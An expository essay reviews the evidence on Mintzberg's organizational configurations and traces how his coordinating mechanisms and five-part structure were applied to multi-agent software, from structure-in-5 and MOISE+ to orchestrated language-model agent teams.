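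The case for contracts goes back to the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who asked why a firm does some work itself and buys the rest. A contract for 5,000 brake pads by March coordinates the supplier and the car maker much as an output standard would. But it also settles who pays if the pads are late, and the car maker can buy from someone else next year. Politics looks like mutual adjustment, except that it is bargaining between groups with different interests.

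Burton and Obel's *The science of organizational design* gives a longer list that includes rules, routines, communication, leadership, trust and incentives. Much of it overlaps with Mintzberg's. Rules and routines standardize work processes, and leadership presumably includes direct supervision. Incentives are harder to fit in. A sales bonus gives two salespeople a reason to work hard, but it doesn't settle which of them should call on a customer, and it may make them compete for the same one. Incentives and trust affect whether people will do their part at all, while Mintzberg's mechanisms mostly concern how their work fits together once they do. A designer needs both, so it seems best to treat Mintzberg's list as a good start.

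### Do organizations fall into clusters?

Mintzberg's evidence for the clusters came from other people's research, which he sorted into types afterwards. In his 1980 article, he identified the Machine Bureaucracy in Woodward's mass producers, a tobacco monopoly studied by Michel Crozier, and Lawrence and Lorsch's container firm. He identified Adhocracy in NASA, Boeing, and the plastics companies that Lawrence and Lorsch studied. Researchers working separately described similar organizations, which is some evidence for the types. But anyone who searches a large literature for five types will probably find examples of each, and those examples don't show how many organizations fit none of them.

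Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring many organizations and grouping them statistically. In 1969 the British researchers Pugh, Hickson and Hinings did this and found four groups: full bureaucracies, workflow bureaucracies, personnel bureaucracies and implicitly structured organizations. Mintzberg matched the workflow bureaucracy to his Machine Bureaucracy and the implicitly structured organization to his Simple Structure. The other two groups have no obvious counterpart among his five configurations.

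Some later studies are also favorable. Johnston and Yetton (1996) found that one of the two information technology organizations they analyzed resembled a Machine Bureaucracy and the other a Divisionalized Form. Reeves, Duncan and Ginter (2003) classified health care organizations and concluded that their results supported but did not duplicate Mintzberg's work. Both studies suggest that his types help people describe organizations, but one covered only two organizations and the other only one industry, so they can't establish how common the types are.

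Mintzberg sometimes found support where the original researcher had not. Johannes Pennings studied stock brokerage offices in 1975, found few links between their environments and their structures, and rejected the idea that the two must fit. Mintzberg pointed out that the complexity of the environment was associated with measures that amounted to decentralization, as his theory predicts. He may well be right, because Pennings had treated all the environmental measures as forms of uncertainty. But Mintzberg picked out the favorable result after seeing all of them. *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs* (Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings, 2013) lists the same study among those that gave the idea of fit only limited support.

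### Do consistent organizations perform better?

Khandwalla's comparison of successful and less successful manufacturers, Mintzberg's main evidence for consistency, appeared in a 1971 report to the firms that took part. Khandwalla found eleven relationships between features that held only in the high performers, two that held only in the low performers, and eight that held in both. If consistency had nothing to do with success, the thirteen relationships found in only one group should have divided roughly evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 11 to 2 in favor of the successful firms would occur by chance about once in ninety times if the thirteen were independent. Because the same features recur in several relationships, they aren't independent, and such a split is more likely to occur by chance than that figure suggests.

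John Child's studies of manufacturers and airlines in the 1970s had similar results. A large firm in a changing market faces a dilemma because its size requires formal rules but its market requires flexibility. According to Van de Ven and colleagues, Child found that firms that performed well gave up some fit with their surroundings to keep their structures consistent, while poorer performers tried to respond to every demand and ended up with contradictory structures. In 1985, Drazin and Van de Ven likewise found no effect on performance when they paired single features of structure and context, but they found a significant effect when they looked at whole patterns.

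*Organizational configurations and performance* (1997), a meta-analysis of 40 tests, found that an organization's configuration partly explains its performance. Together with Khandwalla's and Child's studies, this is decent evidence that the features of a structure need to suit one another. These studies don't specifically support Mintzberg's five forms, because Khandwalla and Child did not compare their firms with those forms and the meta-analysis covered configurations in general.

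### A direct test of the five forms

Doty, Glick and Huber (1993) made that comparison in *Fit, Equifinality, and Organizational-Effectiveness*. They surveyed the top executives of 128 organizations in various American industries, and again a year later, when 85 replied. Fifteen measures described each organization's structure, including its reliance on each coordinating mechanism and the share of its staff in each of Mintzberg's five parts. Six more described its circumstances, such as its age and the complexity of its environment. Two experts on the theory then scored each configuration on the same measures to produce a profile of a perfect example.

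The researchers calculated how far each organization was from each profile. Write *x*ₒⱼ for an organization's score on measure *j*, *x*ᵢⱼ for the score of configuration *i*, and *w*ⱼ for the importance of that measure to the configuration. The distance is

*D*ᵢₒ = √ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ₒⱼ)²

In an invented example, a firm scores 5 on formalization and 3 on training, two equally important measures that run from 1 to 7. The experts give Machine Bureaucracy 7 and 2, so the firm's distance from that profile is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. They give Adhocracy 1 and 6, so the firm's distance from that one is √(4² + 3²), or 5. The firm is classed as a Machine Bureaucracy because that profile is closer, though it matches neither.

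Doty and his colleagues classified every organization twice, once by its structure and once by its circumstances. If Mintzberg was right, most organizations in the circumstances of a Machine Bureaucracy should have had its structure. The two classifications were not significantly associated, even when the researchers compared structure with circumstances a year earlier. Organizations whose structure matched their circumstances were also no more effective than the others.

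Sorting organizations into categories discards information, so the researchers also analyzed how far each organization was from the five forms. They tested three versions of the theory, in which an effective organization should be close to any of the five forms, to the one form that suits its circumstances, or to a suitable mixture. They correlated each version with five measures of effectiveness, within each of the two surveys and across the year between them, for a total of 45 correlations. Five were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and four of those five ran opposite to the prediction. The only significant correlation in the predicted direction was 0.22, which means that closeness to a configuration accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in efficiency.

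Doty and colleagues had expected to confirm Mintzberg's theory, but they found more support for a rival theory by Raymond Miles and Charles Snow, who sorted organizations by strategy as well as structure. A defender protects a stable market with a formal, centralized structure, a prospector looks for new markets with a loose structure, an analyzer combines the two, and a reactor has no consistent pattern. Using the same method on the same organizations, they found that fit with Miles and Snow's types predicted 24 percent of the variation in overall effectiveness.

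This result does not conclusively refute Mintzberg's theory. A single executive described each organization and judged its effectiveness, and an employee or customer might have disagreed on both. The two experts agreed closely about some features of the configurations but only moderately about others, and the researchers conceded that another team might interpret Mintzberg differently. The result for Miles and Snow's theory shows that the questionnaires could detect an effect, but not that the profiles matched what Mintzberg meant. The organization theorist Lex Donaldson, a critic of both theories, thought the study's analysis of Miles and Snow was faulty.

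The sample was also too small to detect weak effects reliably. With 128 organizations, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant more than nine times in ten, but one of 0.1 only about one time in five. So the study could easily have missed a slight advantage for organizations close to Mintzberg's forms, though probably not a large one unless its measures were poor.

In a later survey of 91 American chief executives, *Mintzberg's "pentagon" and organization positioning*, Drago (1998) also found no link between having one of the ideal structures and performing well. Firms with a Simple Structure seemed to do best, but hybrids and firms that scored high on none of the types also did well. The result for Simple Structures needs some caution, because chief executives may be inclined to think well of a structure that revolves around them. The success of firms that resembled none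 of the types is harder to explain with Mintzberg's theory.

### Types or degrees?

Donaldson, a leading defender of contingency theory, raises a more basic objection. The theory holds that an organization performs well when its structure fits its circumstances, and he thinks that structure and circumstances both vary by degree. A firm that grows from 200 employees to 400 needs somewhat more rules and delegation, and more again at 800. If its structure falls behind, performance suffers and managers adjust it, usually by a small step. On this account, organizations lie along a continuum, and one in the middle can perform as well as one at either end. Donaldson called the belief in a few distinct types "McGillomania", after McGill University, where Mintzberg and several like-minded colleagues worked.

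The disagreement is about how well organizations between the types perform. Mintzberg accepted that some hybrids work well, but he expected effective organizations to favor one of the types, whose features suit one another. Drago found no general advantage in doing so. Child's results don't show that Mintzberg was right, because the poorer performers in his study had features that worked against each other, and an organization between the types need not have that problem. For example, a firm can combine a moderate number of rules, moderately trained staff and a moderate amount of delegation without any conflict among them. A designer can therefore accept that consistency matters without believing that Mintzberg's five or seven types are the only ways to achieve it.

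Mintzberg's defenders reply that the configurations are ideal types in Max Weber's sense, deliberately simplified pictures that help people describe organizations and form hypotheses about them, and so shouldn't be tested as descriptions of real organizations. Mintzberg offered the five forms as a "diagnostic tool". For example, if a hospital's surgeons have started filling in hourly activity reports, its director might compare the hospital with a Professional Bureaucracy and notice that someone is trying to run it like a factory. The comparison is useful even if no hospital matches the type. In *Developing Theory about the Development of Theory* (2014), Mintzberg argues more generally that a theory's usefulness matters more than its truth. His example is the theory that the earth is flat, which still works well for building ships, though not for sailing them.

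Donaldson accepted types as mental models but objected to the claim that real organizations come in only a few types. Defending Mintzberg's types as mental models alone gives up a large part of his theory, because he also made the testable prediction that organizations with a consistent structure suited to their situation would be more effective. Even if the types are only a diagnostic tool, different people who use them should reach much the same diagnosis, and organizations that act on it should improve.

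Mintzberg softened the claim in 1989, when he described his trouble with "all those nasty, well functioning organizations that refused to fit". He suggested treating the configurations as forces that pull on every organization, an idea he had sketched in 1979. The machine form, for example, pulls toward efficiency, and Adhocracy pulls toward learning. This version is more believable than one that sorts organizations into fixed types, but Doty and his colleagues did not test it. To do so, someone would have to measure how strong each force is and say beforehand what balance a given organization needs.

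### Where does the theory stand now?

The 1993 test won an award for the journal's best article of the year but started almost no debate about Mintzberg. Of the 218 articles that had cited it by about 2011, five mentioned the negative result and none discussed what it meant for his theory. One of the articles cited both Mintzberg and the test for the claim that organizations outside the common clusters perform worse, although the test had failed to show this for his clusters. When a researcher asked Mintzberg in 2012 whether he had ever responded, he said that all his writing on the subject came before the test. He has since published a full revision of the theory.

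This is partly because the subject went out of fashion. The phrase "organization design" became more common in books until the mid-1980s and then declined. Van de Ven and colleagues saw interest returning by 2013. They reported that earlier studies had supported the idea of fit in relatively simple, stable jobs and organizations, but had given it only limited support in complex, changing ones. They also repeated the conclusion that the 1993 test had found no evidence for Mintzberg's model.

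Researchers still use typologies. Hinings, in *Why should we bother?*, regards configurations both as building blocks for a theory of organizations and as a general tool for classifying them. In *Configurations revisited* (1996), Danny Miller, a former colleague of Mintzberg's and a leading advocate of the approach, complained that researchers often neglected what makes a configuration interesting, which is how its parts depend on one another and the theme that unites them. He also noted that many typologies are never tested and that those that are usually fail, though he still considered Mintzberg's a good one. Fiss (2011) addresses a related problem: some of a type's many features may be irrelevant to performance, so a company that copied every feature of an Adhocracy might get all the benefit from two of them.

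The list of coordination mechanisms is the most useful part of the theory for someone designing a team. The designer can use it to decide whether a rule, a supervisor, a specification or a conversation would best coordinate each pair of connected tasks. The evidence on consistency gives reason to look for choices that undermine each other, such as letting experts use their judgment but requiring approval for every step. But it gives little reason to reorganize a team that works well just because it doesn't resemble any of the configurations.

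The research can't replace trying out alternative structures. A company can rarely compare two structures under the same conditions, so much of the evidence comes from surveys. Burton and Obel recommend testing new designs in simulations and laboratory experiments before adopting them. They studied companies with separate product divisions by combining a computer simulation with a laboratory experiment on incentives, and found that this structure performs well under many but not all conditions.

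## How was the theory used to design software agents before language models?

In the late 1970s, researchers began dividing artificial intelligence programs into parts that ran separately and sent each other messages. They had to decide which part should do each task and which other parts it should send messages to, much as a manager assigns work and reporting lines to employees. Fox (1981), in *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems*, proposed treating these systems like human organizations so that designers could apply organization theory to them. Fox argued that the way to divide a system depends largely on how complex and uncertain its task is and how limited its resources are.

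Fox described several kinds of software hierarchy in 1979, as Horling and Lesser (2005) explain in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*. In the simplest, one program at the top makes all the decisions. In another, each decision is made by a program that has both the information and the authority to make it. In a third, each product line has its own division, much like in Mintzberg's Divisionalized Form.

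A software agent was a program that acted towards a goal without a person directing each step, for example by steering a robot or bidding for a delivery job. Some agents could plan or learn, but only through procedures that programmers had written. If one agent sent another an order, the receiver's code determined how it responded. Designers could therefore make authority reliable by programming agents to follow orders, which they can't do with language-model agents.

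The contract net, which Smith introduced in 1980, assigns work through bidding rather than authority. An agent with a job to assign announces it, other agents bid, and the winner can subcontract parts of the job in the same way. Repeated subcontracting produces a hierarchy that nobody designed. The weakness is that an agent may hire a scarce specialist for a job that other agents could do, even when another agent urgently needs that specialist.

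### Five parts become five programs

Mintzberg's theory entered the design of software agents through Tropos, a method for developing software. Tropos uses actors and their goals to describe both a piece of software and the organization that will use it. Manuel Kolp, Paolo Giorgini and John Mylopoulos presented their organizational approach at a workshop in Seattle in August 2001. In *Multi-Agent Architectures as Organizational Structures*, they say they chose organization theory because they were interested in structures that somebody designs, while theories of communities and social networks explain how structures emerge.

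One of their designs, structure-in-5, turns each of Mintzberg's five parts of an organization into an actor, which in a finished system is a component of the software. The actors depend on one another in four ways:

- In a goal dependency, one actor relies on another to achieve a result.
- A softgoal dependency is similar, but there is no precise test of success. Good strategic management is an example.
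- In a task dependency, the other actor has to carry out a particular activity.
- In a resource dependency, it has to supply something, such as data.

These dependency types overlap with Mintzberg's coordinating mechanisms. A goal dependency is like an output standard, because it specifies the result and leaves the method open. A task dependency could represent either a supervisor's order or a step in a written procedure.

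Giorgini and colleagues worked out the rules of structure-in-5 from Agate, a British advertising agency with about fifty staff, and the sales organization of GMT, a Belgian telecommunications firm. The rules specify which kinds of dependency can link which parts of the structure.

| Who depends on whom | Permitted dependency |
|---|---|
| Strategic apex on middle line, technostructure and support staff | Goal |
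| Middle line, technostructure and support staff on strategic apex | Softgoal |
| Middle line on technostructure and support staff | Goal |
| Operating core on technostructure and support staff | Task or resource |
| Middle line and operating core on each other | Task |

Instructions therefore become more specific as they move down the hierarchy. The apex gives the middle line a result to achieve, and the middle line gives the operating core an activity to perform. A further rule allows only one actor of each kind, and another forbids outsiders from dealing directly with the middle line or the operating core.

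The researchers also wrote the rules in a formal language, so that a designer can check whether a diagram obeys them. For every goal *d* that the apex has delegated, one rule is

Fulfilled(strategic management) → ◆Fulfilled(*d*)

where ◆ means "at some time in the past". Strategic management therefore counts as fulfilled only if the other parts have achieved every goal that the apex gave them. A diagram that passes all the checks is a proper structure-in-5, but the software built from it could still work badly.

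Two companies are little evidence for general rules. In *The Structure-in-5 as an Agent Architectural Pattern*, Do, Faulkner and Kolp apply the design to an e-business system and acknowledge that nobody had yet explored how general the rules are. Taken literally, the rule about outsiders would prevent GMT's salespeople from dealing with customers. The match with Mintzberg's parts is also loose. Agate's technostructure includes receptionists and typists, whom Mintzberg would probably have classed as support staff.

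Structure-in-5 also leaves out the main part of the theory, Mintzberg's predictions about which of an organization's five parts and which coordinating mechanism would dominate in which circumstances. Mintzberg used the five parts to describe organizations in general, but Giorgini and colleagues made them into a single style and listed it alongside others, such as the pyramid, the matrix and the joint venture. Choosing structure-in-5 therefore doesn't commit a designer to any of Mintzberg's configurations. The same diagram fits an advertising agency, which Mintzberg gave as an example of an Adhocracy, and GMT's sales organization, which looks more bureaucratic, with its audits and sales planning.

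### A robot with a strategic apex

The researchers tried out their designs on a standard software engineering problem, how to run a small robot that makes deliveries in an office. The robot has to read its sensors, plan a route and control its wheels, even if something blocks its path, its sensors give conflicting readings or its battery runs low.

In Giorgini and colleagues' version of structure-in-5, the strategic apex is a planner that schedules the robot's mission. The technostructure maintains a model of the robot's surroundings and plans its paths, and the support staff are the sensors. The middle line is a navigator that coordinates the robot's movements, and the operating core runs the motors and wheels.

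They compared this design with three conventional ones. In a control loop, a controller acts, observes the result and adjusts its plans. A layered architecture stacks eight levels, from motor control up to overall supervision, and each level normally communicates only with its neighbors. A task tree breaks a job such as fetching an object into smaller ones, like going to the right place, grabbing the object and lifting it. They also compared it with a joint venture, modeled on Airbus and Eurocopter, in which the components exchange information directly and a joint manager makes the strategic decisions.

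| Quality | Control loop | Layers | Task tree | Structure-in-5 | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | − | − | +− | ++ | ++ |
| Predictability | +− | + | +− | + | ++ |
| Tolerance of failures | + | +− | + | + | + |
| Adaptability | +− | +− | + | + | +− |

Structure-in-5 rated higher than all three conventional designs only on coordination, and at least one of them equaled it on each of the other qualities. The researchers based these ratings on reasoning about the designs. For instance, they rated the layered design lower on coordination because commands often need to skip a level. They expected structure-in-5 to be adaptable because its components are separate, but noted that with only five components, finer adjustments have to be made inside a component.

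Structure-in-5 earned its top rating for coordination because it supposedly separates data from control, with the support staff handling all the data, including the model of the surroundings, and the other four parts handling control. But in Giorgini and colleagues' design, the technostructure holds that model. *Organizational Structures for Multi-Agent Architectures* (Kolp 2002) describes a different version of the robot, which fits the argument. In that version, the support staff keep the model, the technostructure is the planner, and the apex is the interface through which a person controls the robot. The two versions assign the robot's functions to different parts but receive identical ratings, so the ratings seem to reflect the general idea of structure-in-5 more than either robot's design.

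To choose a design, the researchers split the qualities into narrower ones and judged how far each design contributes to them. An algorithm then combined these judgments, using three levels of evidence: full, partial and none. A link marked ++ passes on the level unchanged, while a link marked + passes on partial at most. If a quality requires several narrower ones, it receives the lowest of their levels. Coordination, for example, requires three, so if two have full evidence and one has partial evidence, coordination receives partial. The algorithm selected structure-in-5 for the robot, but it did not check whether the researchers' judgments were correct.

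Kolp and his colleagues were also building both organizational designs with Lego robots. They reported no delivery times, collisions or breakdowns, and conceded that exhaustive evaluations were difficult at that stage. Kolp mentions Mintzberg's contingency factors, including the stability and complexity of the environment, but rates each design only once. The table therefore can't show whether a robot in a quiet office needs a different structure from one in a busy warehouse.

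### Three configurations for a supply chain

Van Aart, Wielinga and Schreiber (2004), in *Organizational Building Blocks for Design of Distributed Intelligent Systems*, used more of Mintzberg's theory. In their framework, the designer breaks the system's overall task into pieces and groups them into jobs. The designer then allocates the jobs to agents, chooses from Mintzberg's original five coordinating mechanisms and arranges the agents in a structure. The framework also appears as a chapter, *Agent Organization Framework* (2005), in van Aart's book on organizational principles for agents.

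The framework includes three of Mintzberg's five configurations, leaving out the Simple Structure and the Divisionalized Form. The Machine Bureaucracy has a single strategy for carrying out its task. In the Professional Bureaucracy, one part of the system examines each case, matches it to a known type and assigns specialized agents to it. The Adhocracy can change its flow of work and shift responsibilities as its environment changes.

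Suppose a supply chain receives an order for 200 chairs. A Machine Bureaucracy would put it through the same steps as every other order, from checking the stock to booking a truck. A Professional Bureaucracy might recognize it as a rush order and pass it to an agent programmed for rush orders. If the usual supplier had just closed, an Adhocracy could give the stock agent the job of finding another.

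The first two descriptions are close to Mintzberg's, although his professionals also control much of their own work and its administration, which agents waiting to be assigned a case do not. The Adhocracy differs more from his version, because Mintzberg treated frequent reorganization as a sign of the form's instability, while this framework defines the form by its ability to reorganize. Horling and Lesser use "adhocracy" in a third sense, for a loose network of agents with no overall design.

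The chapter demonstrates the framework with a case study of supply chain management, which starts by breaking down the task and ends with three architectures, one for each configuration. Its abstract mentions no measured comparison of the three. Such a comparison could have tested Mintzberg's theory better than most studies of companies do, because a designer can give three versions of the same system identical orders, suppliers and delays. If Mintzberg was right, the Machine Bureaucracy should do best when orders are routine, and the Adhocracy when they are complicated and keep changing.

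### What did researchers measure?

Other researchers in the field did measure how structure affects performance. Horling and Lesser cite a series of studies that found large effects, but those studies tested features such as the shape of a hierarchy, not Mintzberg's configurations.

In one of these studies, Yadgar and colleagues (2003) simulated a network of sensors that tracked moving targets. Each group of sensors sent its readings to a leader, which passed them to an agent responsible for a zone. That agent worked out how the targets were moving and sent a summary to the next level, and so on up to an agent with a view of the whole area. The system could handle thousands of sensors and targets. Short hierarchies tracked targets more accurately, while tall ones greatly reduced the computation each agent had to do.

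In Carzo and Yanouzas's experiment with people, by contrast, those in the tall structure made better decisions. The results may differ because the people had more chances to scrutinize a decision as it passed through the hierarchy, whereas the agents merged data at each level and could lose some detail each time. An extra level is probably more useful if its members check the work than if they only summarize it.

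Horling and Lesser survey nine kinds of agent organization and combinations of them, and report general agreement that no single kind suits every situation. Hierarchies handle many agents well if the task divides easily, but they can fail if the top agent fails, much like a Simple Structure that loses its chief. Markets allocate resources well, but their agents may collude. Loose networks can be effective with little overhead, though Horling and Lesser think a more formal structure helps as a system grows or its membership changes more often.

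This supports Mintzberg's general idea that structure should fit circumstances, but gives less support to his early preference for consistent forms. The survey describes systems that deliberately combine several structures. In one sensor network, a sensor could have three or more managers, one responsible for detecting new targets and the others for tracking targets already found. A fixed rule gave tracking priority over detection, the sensor could alternate between competing requests, and the tracking managers negotiated directly when they learned of a conflict. Mixing structures combines their advantages but can also combine their drawbacks, and it requires more sophisticated agents.

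### Writing the organization down

Other researchers developed languages that let designers specify whatever organization they wanted. One of the best known is MOISE+, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) present in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*. They observed that existing systems usually described either an organization's structure or how it functions, and they wanted to describe both. The structural part defines the roles and the relations between them, including who has authority over whom. The functional part sets out the goals and the plans for reaching them, grouped into missions that an agent can take on.

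The deontic part connects the two by stating what an agent in each role may do and must do. If *ρ* is a role, *m* a mission and *t* the period in which the rule applies, then per(*ρ*, *m*, *t*) means that an agent in that role is allowed to commit to the mission, and obl(*ρ*, *m*, *t*) means that it ought to. An obligation always includes permission:

obl(*ρ*, *m*, *t*) ⇒ per(*ρ*, *m*, *t*)

*MOISE+* (Hübner, Sichman and colleagues, 2002) illustrates its model with a soccer team. A designer could, for example, require the goalkeeper to defend the goal for the whole match, but permit and not require a defender to join an attack.

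Hübner's *Organisational Programming* (2009) describes software that reads the specification and applies its rules to the agents through regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, whereas enforcement leaves the action possible but responds to violations. A company can likewise lock a cupboard or discipline whoever opens it. MOISE+ lets a designer state exactly who has authority over whom, but the designer still needs a theory like Mintzberg's, or experiments, to choose a structure.

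### Power, interests and growth

Designers mostly used Mintzberg's ideas about how work and information flow. They mostly ignored his account of power, in which groups such as analysts and middle managers pull an organization towards the form that suits them. This omission seems reasonable for structure-in-5 and van Aart's framework, which are methods for designing one system with an overall purpose. A robot's planner, for example, gains nothing from a more centralized robot, so the designer can choose a structure without worrying that the components will resist it. Agents that represent different owners do have conflicting interests, and researchers studied them in markets and other open systems.

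It does mean that we can't learn much from these designs about Mintzberg's explanation of why real organizations so often have the wrong structure. Wester-Ebbinghaus and Moldt (2008), in *Structure in threes*, also thought that agent researchers had taken too little from organization theory. They complained that agent technology still lacked clear concepts for building software at the level of whole organizations.

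The designers also dropped most of Mintzberg's account of how organizations grow. Ms. Raku's pottery added its parts one at a time, but a structure-in-5 has all five from the start. Some agent systems did grow, by letting an overloaded agent copy itself and give the copy some of its tasks. If the copy was subordinate to the original, the system gained a level of hierarchy. Shehory and colleagues (1998) developed a method for calculating the best time for an agent to copy itself. When the copies' contribution no longer justified the resources they used, the system could merge or delete them.

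## What do Mintzberg's parts and mechanisms correspond to in a language-model team?

The designer of a language-model team can put a coordinating mechanism in the software around the models or in the text the models read. Suppose one agent has to approve another's work before anyone uses it. A program can hold the work back until the approval arrives, or the designer can write "wait for approval" in the instructions of the agent doing the work and rely on the model to comply. This choice hardly arose in older agent systems, where everything an agent did came from code. In a language-model team, it greatly affects how closely the result resembles what Mintzberg described.

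Few researchers have tried to match Mintzberg's theory to teams of language models. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let a designer choose one of his original five mechanisms as a setting. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), an article on testing AI agents, cites him among others for a list of ways to coordinate work, including rules, authority and direct interaction. It adds that an agent working inside a company often needs to recognize and use the mechanisms already there rather than design them. *OrgAgent* (2026) argues that organization theory mostly concerns people and does not explain how to build a structure into a team of models.

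*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls an agent team a "partial organizational analogue". The team has to divide work and combine the results, as a company does, but prompts, memory, schemas and permissions hold it together instead of employment, trust and professional identity. So we should expect some of Mintzberg's ideas to fit agent teams closely and others only loosely.

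### Building the mechanisms

| Coordinating mechanism | What a designer can build | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | An orchestrator that gives orders to other agents | Close |
| Standardization of work processes | A fixed workflow | Close in code, looser in written instructions |
| Standardization of outputs | Output schemas and tests | Close |
| Standardization of skills | Training, or packages of specialized instructions | Fairly close for training, loose for instructions |
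| Standardization of norms | A shared statement of values | Loose |
| Mutual adjustment | Messages, or a shared workspace | Close for messages, looser for a workspace |

Chen and colleagues describe supervision as a supervisor issuing orders, and also mention standardized procedures and outputs. The rest of the table is interpretation, including the judgments about how closely the items match, because most descriptions of this software don't mention Mintzberg.

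The orchestrator is the easiest match because it directs other agents much as Mintzberg's supervisor directs workers. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, calls these agents subagents. Software developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier Anthropic article on what the orchestrator must give each one: an objective, an output format, and guidance on which tools and sources to use. These instructions combine direct supervision with standardization, since the output format is a standard. Mintzberg's supervisor watches people work, but an orchestrator sees less, as a subagent typically works in its own context window and returns only a summary.

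A fixed workflow can be a program that runs the agents in a set order, like the turntable that brought pie crusts to the man with the ladle. An agent can't skip a step, because the program decides when each agent runs. If the workflow is only a written procedure, it depends on the agent to follow it, and procedures written for people leave a lot out. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) explains that companies keep these documents short so people can read them, and that agents lack the unwritten knowledge employees use to fill the gaps. The researchers stored that knowledge separately and combined it with the procedures when generating instructions for agents. On eight workflows derived from the job site Indeed, this raised the rate of functionally equivalent results from 12 to 58 percent.

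An output schema lists the fields that an answer must contain and their types, such as a whole number from 1 to 5. Ordinary software can reject an answer that doesn't fit, and can also run tests on any code an agent writes. This is very close to requiring clay in four-pound lumps. But a schema specifies only the form of an answer, so a rating of 3 fits even if it should have been 5. If no program can judge the content, the designer may add another agent as a verifier. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will simply approve it, so the verifier still needs a standard to check against.

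Skills are harder to match. Like a surgeon, a language model gets its training before it joins the team, mostly from another organization. But six agents running on the same model all have the same training, so designers have to use instructions to make one a surgeon and another an anesthesiologist.

Developers now share many of these instructions as "skills". *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes them as reusable packages of procedures, guidance and supporting resources that an agent can load when it needs them. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined what these packages contain and found that 77 percent recommended best practices, 36 percent explained concepts and 24 percent had rules for delegating or handing off work. In Mintzberg's terms, an agent skill is therefore partly professional training and partly a procedures manual. A skill may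 not be very standard, though, because two agents can have different versions of it. The adaptation study collected 1,126 cases in which developers had changed a published skill to suit their own project.

To standardize norms, a designer can put the same statement of values in every agent's instructions. This is a loose match, because a missionary organization spends a long time indoctrinating its members, while copying a paragraph into each prompt takes no effort and may have little effect. The values a model acquires in training are probably a better counterpart, though the team's designer seldom controls them. The team's structure may also affect which values prevail. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, argues that a central agent's values can spread quickly through a centralized network, with some loss of diversity, and that values spread more slowly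 when every agent is connected to every other.

Mutual adjustment needs only a way for agents to send each other messages. A shared workspace, which researchers often call a blackboard, is a somewhat looser match, because an agent can leave a finding there that no other agent ever reads. Two people in a canoe can hardly ignore each other's strokes. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent reading academic papers identifies an important researcher, and another agent that follows industry news sees this in the workspace and looks into the researcher's company. This is mutual adjustment only because the second agent responded to the finding.

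The five coordination patterns in Anthropic's guide don't match Mintzberg's five original mechanisms one to one. The orchestrator pattern is direct supervision, the verifier pattern relies on output standards, and shared state is mostly mutual adjustment. The other two patterns mix mechanisms. In one, long-lived workers take tasks from a shared queue, and in the other, a router passes each event to the agents subscribed to its topic. None of the five corresponds to standardized skills or norms, which coordinate people without messages and so don't appear in a diagram of who communicates with whom.

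*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification that is common in experiments. It compares independent agents, a centralized team with an orchestrator, a decentralized team whose members exchange messages, and a hybrid of the last two. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same in all four. We can learn about supervision and mutual adjustment from such a comparison, but not much about standardization, which is mostly in the prompts and tools.

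### Finding the five parts

Structure-in-5 had one component for each of the five parts of Mintzberg's organization. Language-model teams seldom have all five, and people often do the work of the parts that seem to be missing.

| Part | Counterpart in an agent team | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operating core | The agents that do the work | Close |
| Strategic apex | The orchestrator together with the user | Loose |
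| Middle line | Orchestrators under another orchestrator | Close, but often absent |
| Technostructure | Mostly the developers | Close for people, loose for agents |
| Support staff | Logging, credentials and similar services | Loose |

These matches are interpretations. The top orchestrator resembles a chief executive when it assigns work, but the managers at Mintzberg's apex also deal with the outside world and play the largest part in forming strategy. In an agent team, the user sets the job and can usually end it at any time. An orchestrator is therefore closer to a foreman with one boss than to Ms. Raku, who runs the pottery company in Mintzberg's example.

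The developers correspond closely to the technostructure. The person who writes the workflow corresponds to Mintzberg's work study analyst, the person who writes schemas and tests corresponds to the planner or quality control engineer, and the people who train the model or write its skills correspond to trainers. Agents can take over part of this role. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2026), language models critiqued how a team had worked and proposed new organizational prompts. Some of these prompts reduced communication and made the team more efficient.

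A verifier could belong to more than one of Mintzberg's parts. If it applies fixed criteria that someone else wrote, it resembles a quality inspector. If it can also order another agent to redo the work, it has a manager's authority, and the team is hierarchical.

Mintzberg's examples suggest that agents that search for documents belong to the operating core rather than the support staff. He treated a university's library and computing center as direct support for teaching and research, unlike the bookstore or the payroll office. The support staff would be services such as logging, or the gateway in Chen and colleagues' system that holds the passwords for the model providers. These are usually ordinary programs that hardly anyone would call members of the team. The support staff is the key part of Adhocracy, but Mintzberg had in mind experts who join projects, and a service such as logging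 has no expertise to contribute.

### Six agents and twelve bridges

Suppose a city has an inspection report on each of twelve bridges, and six agents have to review them and write one report recommending which bridges to repair first. The agents need to coordinate because their urgency ratings can't be compared unless they all use the same standard for a 4 out of 5, and because findings about one bridge can affect the recommendation for another. If the city closes one bridge, for example, its traffic may have to cross another that is also in poor condition.

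To compare the mechanisms, we assume that reviewing a document takes one model call (one run of a model on one input) and writing the final report takes one more. A message is a text that one agent sends to one other agent, so sending the same text to five agents counts as five messages. We also assume that each agent sends its reviews together, no agent has to redo work, and ordinary software hands out the documents and standing instructions. Real agents may need dozens of calls for one long document, but the comparison would be similar.

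| Arrangement | Model calls | Longest chain of calls | Messages | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 13 | 13 | 0 | Earlier documents crowd its context window |
| Direct supervision | 14 | 5 | 10 | The orchestrator misses a link between two bridges |
| Fixed workflow | 13 | 3 | 5 | A document doesn't suit the procedure |
| Output schema | 13 | 3 | 5 | A wrong review passes because its form is right |
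| Specialized instructions | 13 | 3 | 5 | A bridge falls between two specialties |
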